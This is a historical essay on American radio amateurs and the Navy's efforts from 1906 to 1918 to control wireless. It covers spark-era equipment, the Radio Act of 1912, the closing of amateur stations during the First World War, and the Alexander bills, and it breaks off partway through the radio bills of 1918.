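# Radio Amateurs and the Navy's Bid to Control American Wireless, 1917–1919

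## Who were the radio amateurs, and why did the Navy want control of wireless?

Radio amateurs are private people who run radio stations as an unpaid hobby. In the United States they appeared at the turn of the twentieth century, within a few years of Guglielmo Marconi's first demonstrations of wireless telegraphy, and a large share of them were schoolboys. "Wireless" was the word then used for radio, and it meant Morse code far more often than speech. By 1917 the amateurs numbered in the thousands and belonged to rival national leagues. They had sent a message from the East Coast to the West Coast and received the answer in an hour and twenty minutes. They shared the airwaves with shipping lines, commercial telegraph firms and the United States Navy. Naval officers had been pressing for more than ten years to put all wireless under government rules and, at times, under their own command.

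When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government closed every amateur station. After the Armistice, the Navy Department asked Congress for permanent control of wireless. Amateurs and commercial companies campaigned against the bill, and a House committee shelved it in January 1919.

### Sparks, crystals and Morse code

An amateur station of about 1914 had a transmitter and a receiver, which shared an aerial and a ground connection. Many amateurs owned only a receiver. The fullest description of the equipment comes from the American Radio Relay League, which came to dominate the hobby, in a reprint of its magazine's fiftieth-anniversary articles (ARRL, 1965). The League was an interested party, and the reprint praises amateurs on nearly every page, but it is a good guide to coils and condensers.

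The transmitter made radio waves out of sparks. An induction coil, or a transformer in a house with alternating current, stepped up the voltage and charged a condenser, which stored electric charge. Poorer operators favoured the ignition coil from a Ford car. When the voltage grew high enough, a spark jumped a gap between two electrodes, and the charge surged back and forth through the circuit at the frequency to which the operator had tuned it, which was 1.5 million times a second for a wavelength of 200 metres. Part of the energy passed into the aerial, usually two or more parallel wires strung as high as the owner could get them, and left it as a short train of waves that died away. The condenser then recharged and produced another spark. The operator held down a telegraph key for a short run of sparks to send a Morse dot and a longer run to send a dash.

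At the receiving end, the aerial fed a tuning coil, which the listener adjusted to favour one wavelength, and then a detector, most often a crystal of galena, silicon or carborundum. The detector was needed because headphones cannot respond to a current that reverses a million times a second. The crystal let current through mainly in one direction, so each wave train reached the headphones as a single push, and a rapid series of sparks became a buzz that the listener could read as dots and dashes. The receiver had no amplifier, so all the energy that moved the headphone diaphragm came through the air from the distant spark.

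The inventor Lee de Forest announced a better detector, an early vacuum tube called the audion, in October 1906, as Douglas (1987) recounts in *Inventing American Broadcasting*. Amateurs who could find one paid about five dollars for it and at first got only slightly better results than with a crystal. Results improved after Edwin Armstrong, himself an amateur, worked out the regenerative circuit as an undergraduate at Columbia University. The circuit fed part of the tube's output back into its input, which repeatedly amplified weak signals. Amateurs learned of it in early 1915, and a year later at least two firms were selling receivers that used it.

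Spark signals interfered with one another because a wave that dies away quickly spreads over many frequencies. Engineers measured how quickly a wave died away by its "logarithmic decrement", the natural logarithm of the ratio between one swing and the next. The federal law of 1912 allowed a decrement of up to 0.2 and called such a wave "sharp". At 0.2, each swing is about 18 per cent smaller than the one before. The width of the band that holds half the signal's power is the decrement times the frequency, divided by pi. For a station on 200 metres with a decrement of 0.2, that width is about 95 kilohertz, or more than nine of the 10-kilohertz channels that American AM broadcasters now use.

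Many sets were much worse. A beginner could wire a Ford coil directly to aerial and ground with no tuned circuit, and David Moore, first president of the Radio Club of Hartford, remembered that several of these going at once sounded like a frog pond in April. Receivers with one or two tuned circuits could not separate a weak signal from a strong one, so when a neighbour was sending, you could hear only him. An advertisement in QST (1917), the magazine of the ARRL's members, showed a cartoon reader dreaming of hearing a spark coil in the next state through the static and the signal of the one-kilowatt station next door.

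The amateurs' main boast was that they did a lot with very little money. The ARRL claims that by the end of 1915, home-made stations "often not exceeding a hundred dollars in total cost" were frequently outperforming government and commercial plants worth thousands. The gap in cost was real. According to Douglas, one salesman for the National Electric Signaling Company won orders worth $152,000 from the Navy and the United Fruit Company in the summer of 1908.

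The ARRL's first station list, of October 1914, gave one-kilowatt stations ranges of 50 to 350 miles, but the owners supplied those figures. The anniversary volume that includes the list elsewhere puts the range of an average one-kilowatt station in 1914 at 20 or 30 miles, and most spark-coil operators were glad to reach a friend a couple of blocks away. Regeneration then increased these distances, and by 1917 contacts over hundreds of miles were common. Commercial and naval stations, however, needed dependable range. From 1911 federal law required large passenger ships to carry sets that reached 100 miles by day or night, whereas the ARRL's central relay lines shut down in the summer because of static.

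### What the Navy complained of

The Navy was arguing for control of wireless before the amateurs had organisations, and at first its complaints were mainly about companies. In 1906 interference around Boston forced the Navy to send Theodore Roosevelt's messages by torpedo boat to the presidential yacht off Cape Cod. Roosevelt asked Rear Admiral Robley Evans, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, for recommendations. *Renewed Efforts to Establish Control* (Howeth, 1963) describes Evans's proposal that the Navy Department control every wireless station on the coast and carry commercial messages under its own regulations. Private stations inland would not be allowed enough power to reach the sea, and the Secretary of the Navy would have inspectors and the means to close any station that broke the rule. Evans singled out the Marconi stations for not giving way to official messages and for continuing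 to interrupt them. Amateurs were only part of the general problem that anyone could set up a station of any power.

Howeth was a retired Navy captain who plainly sympathized with the service, so his record of disagreement within it carries more weight. The Bureau of Equipment, which ran naval radio, advised against acting on Evans's proposals immediately. It expected that one company would soon win the ship-to-shore business and that the government could then settle the interference with that company. Meanwhile, it wanted to keep encouraging private experiments.

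By then amateurs were causing trouble too. White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* lists complaints about interference with the naval station at Newport in 1906, an amateur in 1907 who maliciously jammed the Washington Navy Yard and whom no law could stop, and a blocked attempt in 1909 to reach the battle fleet on its way home from its world cruise. When the Boston naval station complained, some amateurs replied along the lines of "Who ever heard of the navy, anyway?" Other Boston amateurs handled the Navy's traffic when its stations broke down. White attributes part of the Navy's difficulty to its primitive equipment. Amateurs usually replied to complaints with the same point, saying that they had tuned receivers and the Navy should buy some. Even Representative Ernest Roberts of Massachusetts, who wanted regulation, told a House subcommittee in 1910 that government and commercial operators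 interfered with each other.

Safety at sea gave the Navy its strongest public argument. In January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with another ship off Nantucket, and its wireless call brought help that saved about 1,650 people from the two vessels; six died. Such rescues made it easier to argue that nobody should be free to drown out a distress call. Lieutenant Commander David Todd, head of the Navy's Radio Division, made this argument in a November 1911 paper, which Howeth (1963) quotes at length in *Achievement of Federal Regulation*. Todd complained that anyone could put up a station anywhere and transmit on any wavelength at any hour, so storm warnings, time signals and distress calls might not get through. He wanted the Department of Commerce and Labor to license every station. He added that it would be better still if the Navy provided all the shore stations that dealt commercially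 with ships, since stations under one control would interfere with each other least.

A worry about discipline on the air lay behind this. Government witnesses gave Congress hundreds of pages of radio logs full of abuse, obscenity and idle chatter, and a few amateurs had sent out false reports of wrecks. Secrecy does not appear in Evans's memorandum, though it mattered greatly later. According to Howeth, commercial firms wanted the 1912 rule that forbade operators to disclose messages they overheard, and the government departments accepted it.

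The last grievance was foreign control. The British-controlled Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America, usually called American Marconi, led the commercial business, and Marconi operators refused as a matter of policy to exchange messages with ships and stations that used rival equipment. American officials said the steamer *Vaterland* had refused to tell a government vessel about a drifting wreck because the vessel's set was of another make. At the Berlin radio conference of 1906, the American delegates fought for a rule that every ship and shore station must communicate with every other. The British, bound by contracts with Marconi, opposed the rule and lost. The Senate then left the treaty unratified for more than five years. John Griggs, a former Attorney General who had become president of American Marconi, led the opposition at the hearings, arguing that compulsory exchange took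 the company's property for its competitors' use. Naval officers concluded that a foreign-dominated company could block American policy in the Senate.

### The bills of 1908 to 1911

Three bills followed in the spring of 1908, and the companies attacked them at once. Senator Hale's would have charged fixed stations engaged in interstate or foreign communication $100 a year for a licence. By the ARRL's later figure for the price of an amateur station, an amateur who communicated across a state line would have paid as much for his licence every year as for the station itself. The bill would also have set severe penalties for interfering with official messages and let the President abolish licences in wartime. *Electrical World*, the leading trade journal, protested that it would make the ether "in time of peace an appendage of the military establishment". The companies believed the two House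 bills, by Representatives Peters and Shephard, would have made radio a government monopoly, and John Bottomley of American Marconi objected in those terms. The rival United Wireless company opposed the Hale bill as bitterly as Marconi did. Congress adjourned without voting on any of the three.

Roberts tried a gentler method in late 1909. His resolution would have set up a board of seven to draft rules for all stations, with three members from government departments, three from commercial interests and one independent scientist. It had no seat for an amateur. Roberts opened the hearings by assuring amateurs that he did not mean to put them out of business, but they and the manufacturers who sold them parts flooded the subcommittee with resolutions. The Roberts resolution got a favourable committee report and went no further. In 1910 the Junior Wireless Club of New York sent its president,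 W. E. D. Stokes Jr., to Washington to oppose a Senate bill by Chauncey Depew. Sunday Magazine's *Wireless Wonder Aged 14 Amazes Senate Committee* retells the visit of the boy, who already held wireless patents.

American Marconi and the amateurs were allies only when they had a common opponent. The ARRL's history credits small clubs and a few capable spokesmen with blocking the bills of 1906 to 1911, but acknowledges that Marconi helped them, "not necessarily through any love for amateurs". The company sold tuned equipment and readily agreed that everyone else's was inferior. Yet Howeth notes that Marconi sent nobody to the Roberts hearings. The main corporate opponent there was National Electric Signaling, whose spokesman asked only "to be let alone". In March 1912 a Marconi employee, Alfred Goldsmith, wrote to the *New York Times* comparing amateurs with untuned spark sets to careless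 children banging tin pans.

### The Radio Act of 1912

By 1912 some form of radio law was coming. The organisers of the next international conference had withdrawn America's invitation because the country had not ratified the Berlin treaty, and the Senate hurried to approve the treaty that April. Howeth points out that the Senate subcommittee had already reported the bill that became the Radio Act when the *Titanic* sank that same month. The sinking, which people often credit with producing the act, made its passage certain. This time Charles Stewart of the Wireless Association of Pennsylvania, the only amateur body with a representative at the hearing, asked for minor changes and promised to support any law that would bring proper control, but American Marconi filed objections.

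President Taft signed the Act on 13 August 1912. Its text, in Lewis's compilation *Radio Laws of the United States* (1931), required a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor for any station whose signals crossed a state line or interfered with signals from outside the state. Anyone who ran such a station without a licence risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of their apparatus. A licensed person had to be in charge whenever a station was working. No licence was needed for listening, or for sending messages that stayed within one state and did not interfere with signals from outside it.

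The Act's fifteenth regulation restricted amateurs without naming them. A private station not engaged in genuine commercial business, or in developing apparatus for sale, could not transmit on a wavelength above 200 metres or feed its transformer more than one kilowatt. Within five nautical miles of a naval or military station, the limit was half a kilowatt. Ships used 300 and 600 metres, and the range from 600 to 1,600 metres was closed to ordinary private and commercial stations. That left the amateurs with the short waves, which most engineers thought nearly useless for distance. The government could not penalise them for a broad or impure signal until it had tested the transmitter, notified the owner in writing and given him a chance to adjust it.

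Two further provisions favoured the state. Where no commercial station within 100 nautical miles gave ships a constant service, the Navy was to open its own stations to paying public business as far as its government work allowed. This gave the Navy a lawful place in the commercial trade, at rates that Congress could control. Captain Bryant of the Naval Communication Service (1919) later recalled that the Navy had built its chain of coastal stations to serve merchant vessels as well as warships. Every licence, including those that amateurs took out after 1912, also had to provide that "in time of war or public peril or disaster" the President could close any station and have its apparatus removed, or hand the station to a government department on payment of just compensation.

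Amateurs later described the 200-metre rule as a plot. In a 1922 version of the story, officials had said "Put 'em down below 200 meters, and they'll soon die out", and the ARRL's anniversary volume repeats the gist. White doubts the story, with good reason, because an amateur advocate had proposed the same limit. In February 1912 Hugo Gernsback, who sold wireless parts by mail and published the hobby magazine *Modern Electrics*, suggested restricting amateurs to one kilowatt and 200 metres. Gernsback (1912) also wanted amateurs to have everything above 1,000 metres, but the law did not include this. By Howeth's figures, an earlier draft of the bill set the amateurs' boundary at 300 metres, which Congress then tightened.

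In practice, amateurs were not strictly confined to wavelengths of 200 metres or less. The Commerce Department granted selected amateurs special licences for longer waves, and in April 1916 it approvingly published a letter from the Atlanta Radio Club which mentioned that many local amateurs were breaking the rules by using wavelengths over 200 metres. Officials were less tolerant when the armed services were affected. For a time that year, the government refused to issue or renew any amateur licence in Texas south of Austin because of how amateurs there had behaved towards War Department stations.

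### Leagues, claims and licences

The law limited each station's reach, so amateurs relayed messages to send them further. In the spring of 1914 Hiram Percy Maxim, the Hartford engineer who invented the firearm silencer, wanted to buy an audion from an amateur in Springfield, Massachusetts, thirty miles away. His one-kilowatt set could not reach Springfield, so he asked a boy in Windsor Locks, between the two, to pass the message on. This gave Maxim the idea for a national organisation, and in April the Radio Club of Hartford agreed to sponsor the American Radio Relay League, which he ran with the eighteen-year-old Clarence Tuska. By September the League had mapped 237 relay stations in thirty-two states and Canada. Maxim then persuaded the Commerce Department to let approved stations well away from the coast use 425 metres for relay traffic. The League broke with the Hartford club in early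 1915, and that December Maxim and Tuska started the magazine *QST* at their own expense.

It had competitors. The Junior Wireless Club, founded in 1909, had become the Radio Club of America, a small, technically strong group largely confined to New York. Gernsback launched the Radio League of America in late 1915 through his magazine *The Electrical Experimenter*. It was free to join and organised its own relays. The National Amateur Wireless Association began around the same time with the backing of *The Wireless Age*, a magazine affiliated with American Marconi, and had Marconi as its nominal president. The association urged boys to drill as military signallers, and in January 1916 it printed an endorsement from Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy.

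The two relay leagues co-operated at first and then fell out. On Washington's birthday in 1916 the Radio League of America sent a message across the country by amateur relay, and Maxim took part. By December he was writing in *QST* that he had heard rumours of such an attempt but had no positive evidence. Gernsback's magazine refused *QST*'s advertisements. *QST* warned its readers in February 1917 that working with other relay bodies could lead to all amateurs losing their licences, and the rival organiser William Kirwan called the ARRL's people "struggling nonentities".

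Membership figures from this period need to be treated with caution. Gernsback's earlier Wireless Association of America, which had no fees or membership obligations, claimed 10,000 members about a year after its founding in 1909. By the ARRL's count, the country then had about 600 active transmitters, excluding small spark coils. In 1912 Gernsback headed a letter to the *New York Times* "400,000 Wireless Amateurs". The ARRL had 635 members in December 1915, 961 six weeks later and about 4,000 in the spring of 1917, but its 1917 constitution opened membership to anyone interested in radio, so even the last figure is not a count of stations. Licence figures are more reliable. More than 5,000 amateurs held licences by the end of June 1914, and perhaps twice as many transmitters were in use, since many owners of small sets never applied.

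After war broke out in Europe in 1914, the Navy had a new reason to watch the amateurs. President Wilson made it responsible for ensuring that American stations did not breach the country's neutrality. Amateurs helped in at least one case, when Charles Apgar recorded the signals of a German-owned station on Long Island on wax cylinders. The ARRL's history credits his evidence with the station's closure. The Navy also used its new authority against amateurs, banning them from sending or receiving in the West for a few months in 1915, while the United States was still at peace. The chief of the Navy's Bureau of Navigation reported that one district had kept its amateur stations shut long enough to teach the owners to send as little as possible.

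## How were amateur stations shut down during the war?

In March 1917, when war with Germany looked close, QST proposed that amateurs keep their receivers if the government silenced their transmitters, so that they could listen for illegal signals as "a thousand pairs of listening ears" (quoted in White). The Navy wanted much broader control. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, a letter of 30 March, Daniels (1917) asked the President to go to Congress. He wanted the government to operate every private station that the military could use, and to close any that could interfere with the fleet or endanger the country. He also asked for power to buy certain stations and run them "in peace and war".

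The 1912 Act already let Wilson shut stations in wartime, so he did not need a new law. He issued his order on 6 April, the day the United States declared war. Under the State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), the government "shall" take over the stations that the Navy needs for its communications, and all the others "may be closed". Wilson left enforcement to Daniels, who was to do whatever he thought necessary. The order does not mention amateurs, receivers or aerials, so the Navy had to decide what to do about them.

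The Navy began taking control the next day. One of its first acquisitions was American Marconi's high-power station at New Brunswick, New Jersey, which became the main wartime radio link with Europe. The magazine Radio Broadcast, in a later account friendly to the Navy, wrote that the government "promptly" took over every private station. That is true of the commercial stations, but the Navy had no use for amateurs' spark coils and closed their stations instead.

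Amateurs received the order to shut down by letter. QST's *War!* (1917) reproduces the notice, which is on Commerce Department letterhead with a Navy lieutenant's signature block. The amateur had to lower all aerial wires to the ground at once, disconnect his transmitter and receiver from both aerial and earth, and keep them disabled until the government revoked the order. He also had to confirm on an enclosed form that he had complied. Anyone who failed to return the form promptly could expect a "rigid investigation".

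Ten days after the declaration of war, Daniels tightened the terms for closing stations. A Washington dispatch of 16 April, headed *Failure of Owners to Comply With U. S. Order to Be Punished*, reports that he had suspended the licences of all stations on shore for the rest of the war. A station now counted as closed only when its owner had lowered, coiled and sealed the antenna, broken the ground connection, and dismantled and packed away the apparatus. The government would confiscate the equipment of owners who did not comply, and those who kept operating would be "under suspicion of being an enemy alien". Wilson signed a second order on 30 April, which the American Presidency Project lists as No. 2605A, "Taking Over Necessary and Closing Unnecessary Radio Stations".

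### The ban on listening

The Navy banned receiving as well as sending, but its legal basis for the ban on receiving was weaker. Under the 1912 Act, as Lewis prints it, the President's power to close stations rested on a term in every licence, which licensed amateurs had accepted. People who only listened, or whose small transmitters did not reach beyond their own state, needed no licence and so had not accepted the term. White mentions doubts about the government's authority to forbid listening, and the wording of the Act supports them. The Navy could have replied that the term refers to "any station". The notice to amateurs also relied on "all other authority vested in" the President, presumably to cover such gaps.

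The ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I* states that private citizens could not own a transmitter or receiver in working order. They could keep the parts, though later accounts sometimes describe the rule as a ban on owning radio equipment. The Act provided for "just compensation", but the phrase follows the clause on government use of a station, so an amateur who had only taken down and stored an aerial had little to claim.

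On 16 July 1918, fifteen months after the amateurs went silent, Congress passed a joint resolution allowing the President to supervise or take possession of all or part of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system whenever he thought it necessary for national security or defence. Unlike his earlier authority over radio, this power did not depend on the terms of a licence. The President set the owner's compensation, and an owner who thought it too low received 75 per cent of it and could sue for more.

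Unlike the 1912 Act, the resolution also required control to end when the President proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty. The resolution made no practical difference to amateurs, whose stations were already closed. The time limit mattered more to the Navy, which would need another law to keep running other people's stations in peacetime.

### Seals, sheriffs and hidden aerials

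Who checked on amateurs varied from place to place. *Shut Down and Called Up*, an online history built largely from QST's 1917 issues, describes two cities that acted quickly. In Baltimore the local radio club helped form "sealing parties", partly to show the public that organised amateurs were co-operating. By July they had closed more than 235 stations, some while the owners were out, and met no opposition. In Buffalo the state governor gave the work to the county sheriff and the local police, who had closed over three hundred stations by mid-April. The city also set up a receiver in the federal building to catch anyone still on the air. M. B. West, an organiser of the ARRL's relay lines, became the government's radio censor for the Buffalo district.

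Other places were slower. The Baltimore club claimed nobody had yet closed any stations in Washington and some in Philadelphia were still working, though it may have been boasting about its own efforts. In California, the San Jose Evening News' *Treason to Possess Wireless Stations* (1917) reported on 23 April that a government representative had found several sets in operation. The city manager, Thomas Reed, threatened to confiscate them until the end of the war. He said keeping a station was treason, even if boys were running it. He was wrong about the law, since the 1912 Act made operating without a licence a misdemeanour, and he also attributed the order to the War Department.

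The Baltimore and Buffalo figures total at least 535 stations, less than a tenth of the six thousand or more amateurs the ARRL's history counts in the United States when it entered the war. They show that stations in those cities did close, but not how many amateurs elsewhere complied.

*Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) gives the best description of the national policing. Naval operators at listening stations around the country searched wavelengths from 50 to 50,000 metres for signals they could not identify as Allied. When they heard one, they alerted three direction-finding stations placed in a triangle. Each took a bearing on the signal, and the point where the three lines crossed located the sender to within about a mile. Investigators then drove to the neighbourhood and looked for suspicious wires. Amateurs had used wire clothes-lines, disused telephone lines, iron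 fences and chicken netting as aerials. The investigators confiscated the whole installation, frightened the owner and made sure the newspapers heard about it.

These methods soon silenced the transmitters, but receivers were harder to find because they emit little for a direction finder to detect. The Navy therefore sent trained observers, many of them former amateurs who knew how aerials could be hidden, around the country to look for them. One station in the Bronx was found by chance. Two young electrical engineers had run a fine enamelled wire around the tops of two apartment houses, under the cornices, where nobody could see it from the street or the roof. An electrician repairing the doorbells put his hand under the railing, felt the wire and followed it to a third-floor window. Inside, investigators found a long-distance receiver and a log of signals from Paris, Rome and the German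 station at Nauen. The two men proved their citizenship and loyalty, but Boucheron thought they might otherwise have been interned.

Boucheron insists that offenders were a very small share of amateurs. But he was writing for Gernsback's new magazine, Radio Amateur News, whose readers would have welcomed that claim, and he gives no count of offenders, seizures or hidden receivers. He mentions no prosecutions, and the penalties he describes are confiscation and a scare, which suggests that the Navy was content to get the equipment off the air. It probably succeeded with nearly all the transmitters, but no one knows how many people kept listening in secret.

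Some amateurs who had complied came under suspicion anyway. In Philadelphia a neighbour reported odd noises from the house of James Nassau, a known amateur, and local police and Secret Service men arrived late one evening. *Shut Down and Called Up* says that he had packed his station away long before. The noise came from a telegraph key and buzzer that he and some friends were using to practise Morse code. One of the investigators admitted that he had never seen a wireless set.

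QST looked for experiments that the rules still allowed. In July 1917 its pseudonymous humorist, The Old Man, wrote a story about a transmitter connected to a "phantom antenna", a circuit that absorbs the transmitter's power without radiating it. An editorial in the same issue seriously recommended such experiments. Lieutenant Commander Reed Fawell of the Navy replied that there could be "no radiotelegraphic experiments at all". He said people could use coils and condensers in medical equipment or for other purposes unrelated to radio, and suggested that amateurs spend the time learning American Morse, the code used on land telegraph lines. The magazine withheld a planned article on phantom antennas and complained that its readers could now only "read radio books and think radio thoughts".

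### Amateurs in uniform

The League had offered its services well before the closure. According to the ARRL, Maxim wrote to the Secretaries of War and the Navy in late 1915, and in October 1916 the League ran a test to convince the Navy that amateurs could relay messages at short notice. A resolution that QST printed in May 1917 placed "all its resources" at the government's disposal. The League mainly proposed to help with policing. Its members, more than three thousand by its own count, would report on every wireless plant in their districts and help shut down secret stations that were passing information to the enemy. It is unclear whether many such stations existed. The naval history on the website United States Early Radio History records that before America entered the war, investigators followed up many reports of unauthorised stations breaching the country's neutrality and found none.

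The Navy wanted the amateurs as operators. According to the ARRL's history, Lieutenant McCandlish of the New York Navy Yard sent for Maxim and the League's general manager, Arthur Hebert, and asked for five hundred men within ten days, along with receivers from the better stations. The League put out a last call over the stations still working and, according to the history, met the deadline. The May issue of QST confirms the request but went to press too early to report the result. The men were to staff patrol stations along the coast, four to each headquarters station, for six hours a day. Pay started at $30 a month, with $60 for uniform and equipment.

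In July QST began a drive to recruit two thousand more volunteers. They cut an enrolment form out of the magazine, took it to a recruiting office for a physical examination and posted it to the League. The Navy trained them at Harvard, the Brooklyn Navy Yard and Mare Island in California, and later at Columbia University. By August it was offering between $32.50 and $72 a month, depending on grade. At least one woman with an amateur call sign, a Mrs. Candler, joined the reserve.

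The armed forces had good reason to want amateurs. Tuska, who joined the Army's Air Service and trained radio operators at Camp McClellan, said that an amateur could be ready in as few as a hundred hours, while a recruit with no experience took fifteen or sixteen weeks. Tuska had helped to found the League and was hardly neutral, but he had taught the men he was comparing. Edwin Armstrong, the inventor of the regenerative receiver, ran the Signal Corps' radio laboratory in Paris, where he devised the superheterodyne, the circuit used in most later receivers. The ARRL's history calls Allied superiority in communications "the deciding factor" in many close fights and gives amateurs much of the credit, but it offers no evidence beyond testimonials.

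The number of amateurs who served is uncertain, but a total in the low thousands is plausible. The League's history says that between 3,500 and 4,000 were in uniform during the war, but that the records "have never been fully tabulated". The lower figure is the sum of the first call for five hundred, the second for two thousand and an estimated thousand who followed, so it looks like recruiting targets plus a guess. Continelli's *The Wayback Machine*, a much later newsletter history, puts the number at almost 5,000 and gives no source. If the League is right that there were six thousand or so trained amateurs, its estimate means that more than half of them enlisted. Boucheron also says that most enlisted, but he gives no figures.

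### What was left of the League

Recruiting drained the League's membership, and QST shrank from 100 pages in April 1917 to 44 in August. Advertisers cancelled their contracts because nobody could use what they sold, and subscriptions lapsed as readers left for training camps. Tuska, who owned and edited the magazine and was himself of military age, used the June issue to appeal for a helper "with a more or less defective anatomy", meaning somebody the services would reject. Nothing in the September issue suggested that the magazine was about to close, but it was the last for nineteen months, and Tuska joined the Army.

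The League's directors had held their last regular meeting on 21 April 1917. When Hebert reported to them in February 1919, every membership had lapsed and the treasury held $33. The amateurs' licences had also expired, so they would have to apply for new ones even after the government let them transmit again.

Continelli also reports an unpaid printing bill of $4,700. According to the ARRL's history, the League agreed in 1919 to buy QST from Tuska for roughly that sum, which included several months of unpaid printing bills. The printing debt was therefore smaller than Continelli reports, and Tuska's magazine had owed it.

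## What would the Navy's bills have done?

The Navy's wartime control of stations it did not own would end when peace came. Josephus Daniels needed a new law to keep control of wireless in peacetime, and he had wanted one since before the United States entered the war.

His two main attempts went through the House committee chaired by Joshua Alexander of Missouri. H.R. 19350, heard in January 1917, left private companies in business on terms that favoured the government. H.R. 13159, heard in December 1918, provided for government ownership of the stations. People called both bills "the Alexander bill", a name Modern Electrics had used in 1912 for the measure that became the Radio Act.

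### The bill of 1917

Officials from several departments wrote the first version together, and the Department of Commerce discussed it with the radio companies at an informal meeting on 21 November 1916. Alexander then introduced the draft in the House almost unchanged. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) sets out the draft's main sections beside the objections of Edward Nally, vice-president and general manager of American Marconi.

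The bill would have most affected the trade in messages between ships and the shore. Section 5 would have opened government stations to general public business, which the 1912 Act allowed only where ships lacked a commercial service. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce fix the companies' rates, but not the government's. Nally pointed out that the Navy could then undercut its competitors until they closed. Section 6 would have let the Navy buy any coastal station that its owner wished to sell, at a reasonable valuation. Nally complained that the draft did not specify who would judge what was reasonable, and he took the section as a sign that the government wanted the companies gone.

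A company that hoped to compete by building better stations would have met other obstacles. The 1912 Act, as Lewis prints it, already let the Secretary revoke a licence for cause. Section 7 of the bill barred him from licensing a new station if he thought it would seriously interfere with a government or commercial station nearby, and section 8 let him decide before anyone built a station whether to license its apparatus. Nally thought one official's opinion could keep a new invention off the air. Section 23 limited the number of shore stations and prevented existing ones from changing their equipment. The Marconi companies had been trying since 1915 to buy rights to the machines that would replace the spark transmitter, so this rule could have forced them to keep equipment they already expected to scrap.

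Section 20 of the bill would also have closed the frequencies "between 75 and 1,500" to the companies. Howeth gives no unit, but if he means kilocycles, the range is 200 to 4,000 metres, far wider than the one the Act of 1912 had closed. Section 21 would have left a limited number of frequencies for commercial traffic with ships.

The 1912 Act had fixed the limit on a spark signal's decrement, and Section 17 would have let the Secretary choose it. Nally expected disputes, because engineers could not yet calculate a new station's decrement before building it. More generally, he complained that the officials wanted to cure interference by allowing fewer stations on fewer wavelengths instead of paying for research into its causes. He had a point about the longer term, since steadier signals would occupy a narrower range of wavelengths. But most stations in 1916 still used spark transmitters,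 and while they did, fewer stations meant less interference.

Together, these sections would have made selling attractive to a company without forcing it to sell. The government would have set the company's prices, competed with it at any price it chose, restricted its wavelengths, limited its chances to expand, and stood ready to buy it out.

Section 9, which affected amateurs most, would have let the President close any station at his discretion, in peace as well as in an emergency, with just compensation to the owner. American Marconi replied that it had already offered its whole organisation to the government for use in a war, and saw no reason to extend these powers to peacetime. The change would have been larger for an amateur, who could have lost his hobby in peacetime and been compensated only for a few dollars' worth of equipment. The other changes Howeth lists were not aimed at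 amateurs. If the frequencies in section 20 are in kilocycles, the closed range began at 200 metres, just where the amateurs' wavelengths ended. The American Radio Relay League supported the bill, to the surprise of the other amateur associations, which opposed it.

The bill also limited the share of a radio company's stock that foreigners could own and barred them from serving as its officers. Nally did not mention this provision at the November meeting. According to Howeth, Nally did not want to reveal how much of American Marconi foreigners owned. During the war, the U.S. Shipping Board asked the company for an affidavit that Americans owned more than half its stock, and it could not supply one.

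Engineers objected to the bill on broader grounds. Arthur Kennelly of Harvard, the president of the Institute of Radio Engineers, argued that peacetime regulation could turn into confiscation and had already slowed invention in the government-owned systems of several European countries. David Sarnoff, who read Kennelly's letter to the meeting for the Institute, worked for American Marconi, so the engineers' protest was not entirely separate from the company's.

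### Daniels asks for all the stations

Five weeks after the meeting, in a letter of 26 December 1916, Daniels openly described the bill as a way to take commercial firms out of the ship-to-shore business. He then asked Congress to go further and provide for the purchase, within two years, of every commercial station in the United States, Alaska, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and Swan Island in the Caribbean. He also wanted no new licences for commercial stations. The request covered the large transoceanic stations as well as the small ones that served ships. Section 6 of the bill had relied on willing sellers, whereas the new request set a deadline for the purchases.

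Daniels's reasons were interference, duplicated effort and poor discipline on the air. He added that the stations had to be in government hands before the first hint of possible hostilities. Part of the plan predated his time in office and had also been proposed outside the Navy. According to the website United States Early Radio History, the Commissioner of Navigation, who reported to the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, suggested government ownership of all coastal ship-to-shore stations in his report for the year to June 1911.

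The hearings lasted from 11 to 26 January 1917 and fill the 447 pages of the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Radio communications* (1917). Supporters spoke first, and opponents followed a week later. The committee had not finished with the bill when the United States broke off relations with Germany, and it never sent the bill to the full House. In April the Navy took over the stations under its wartime powers, so the bill was no longer urgent.

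### Buying the stations without a law

During the war the Navy bought much of what Congress had not given it by law. Its officials believed that the British meant to dominate world radio after the war, and the Marconi companies' dealings had strengthened that belief. In 1915 British Marconi had negotiated with General Electric for exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a generator that produced a steady radio wave and worked far better than a spark transmitter over long distances. The talks stopped because Britain was short of foreign exchange. The Marconi interests later tried to buy the patents on another steady-wave transmitter, the arc, from the Federal Telegraph Company of California.

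The Navy bought Federal's stations. Its officials also persuaded the Shipping Board to buy the wireless sets on all American seagoing ships, and the Navy then bought American Marconi's coastal stations. Howeth, a writer on the Navy's side, admits that the officials used "wartime necessity as a reason" and that they wanted to remove British influence and, if possible, establish a government monopoly.

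American Marconi's announcement to its employees suggests that it was glad to make the sale. Marconi Service News (1919), its staff magazine, reported in January that the company had sold the government all its small coast stations and the apparatus on some three hundred ships. Nally praised Daniels for dealing with the company "with the utmost fairness". The company had sold the business that the 1917 bill threatened but kept its large stations for transoceanic traffic, which it called by far the most important part of its activities. It hoped that the government, which now had what it needed for domestic wireless, would not seek the large stations as well.

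Daniels still needed a statute for three reasons. First, owning the coastal stations did not stop anyone from building new ones, and once the wartime powers lapsed, American Marconi could build more stations and equip ships again. When it announced the sale, the company said it would in future sell ship sets as well as lease them. Second, the high-power stations remained private property and would go back to their owner. Third, the Navy needed permission to carry commercial messages through the stations it had bought, which Congress gave it in June 1920 for places without adequate commercial service.

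### The bills of 1918

Radio bills came before Congress several times in 1918, and the early ones did not threaten amateurs. By the amateurs' later account, Hiram Percy Maxim of the American Radio Relay League persuaded the sponsors of a spring bill to exempt amateur stations. A bill on commercial radio that summer also exempted them. The League attended a hearing on it and accepted the Navy's assurance that it did not want to kill amateur radio. The Padgett bill may have been one of these two. Hugo Gernsback's magazine, Electrical Experimenter (1919), preferred it to Alexander's bill and said it gave amateurs exactly the privileges they had enjoyed before the war.

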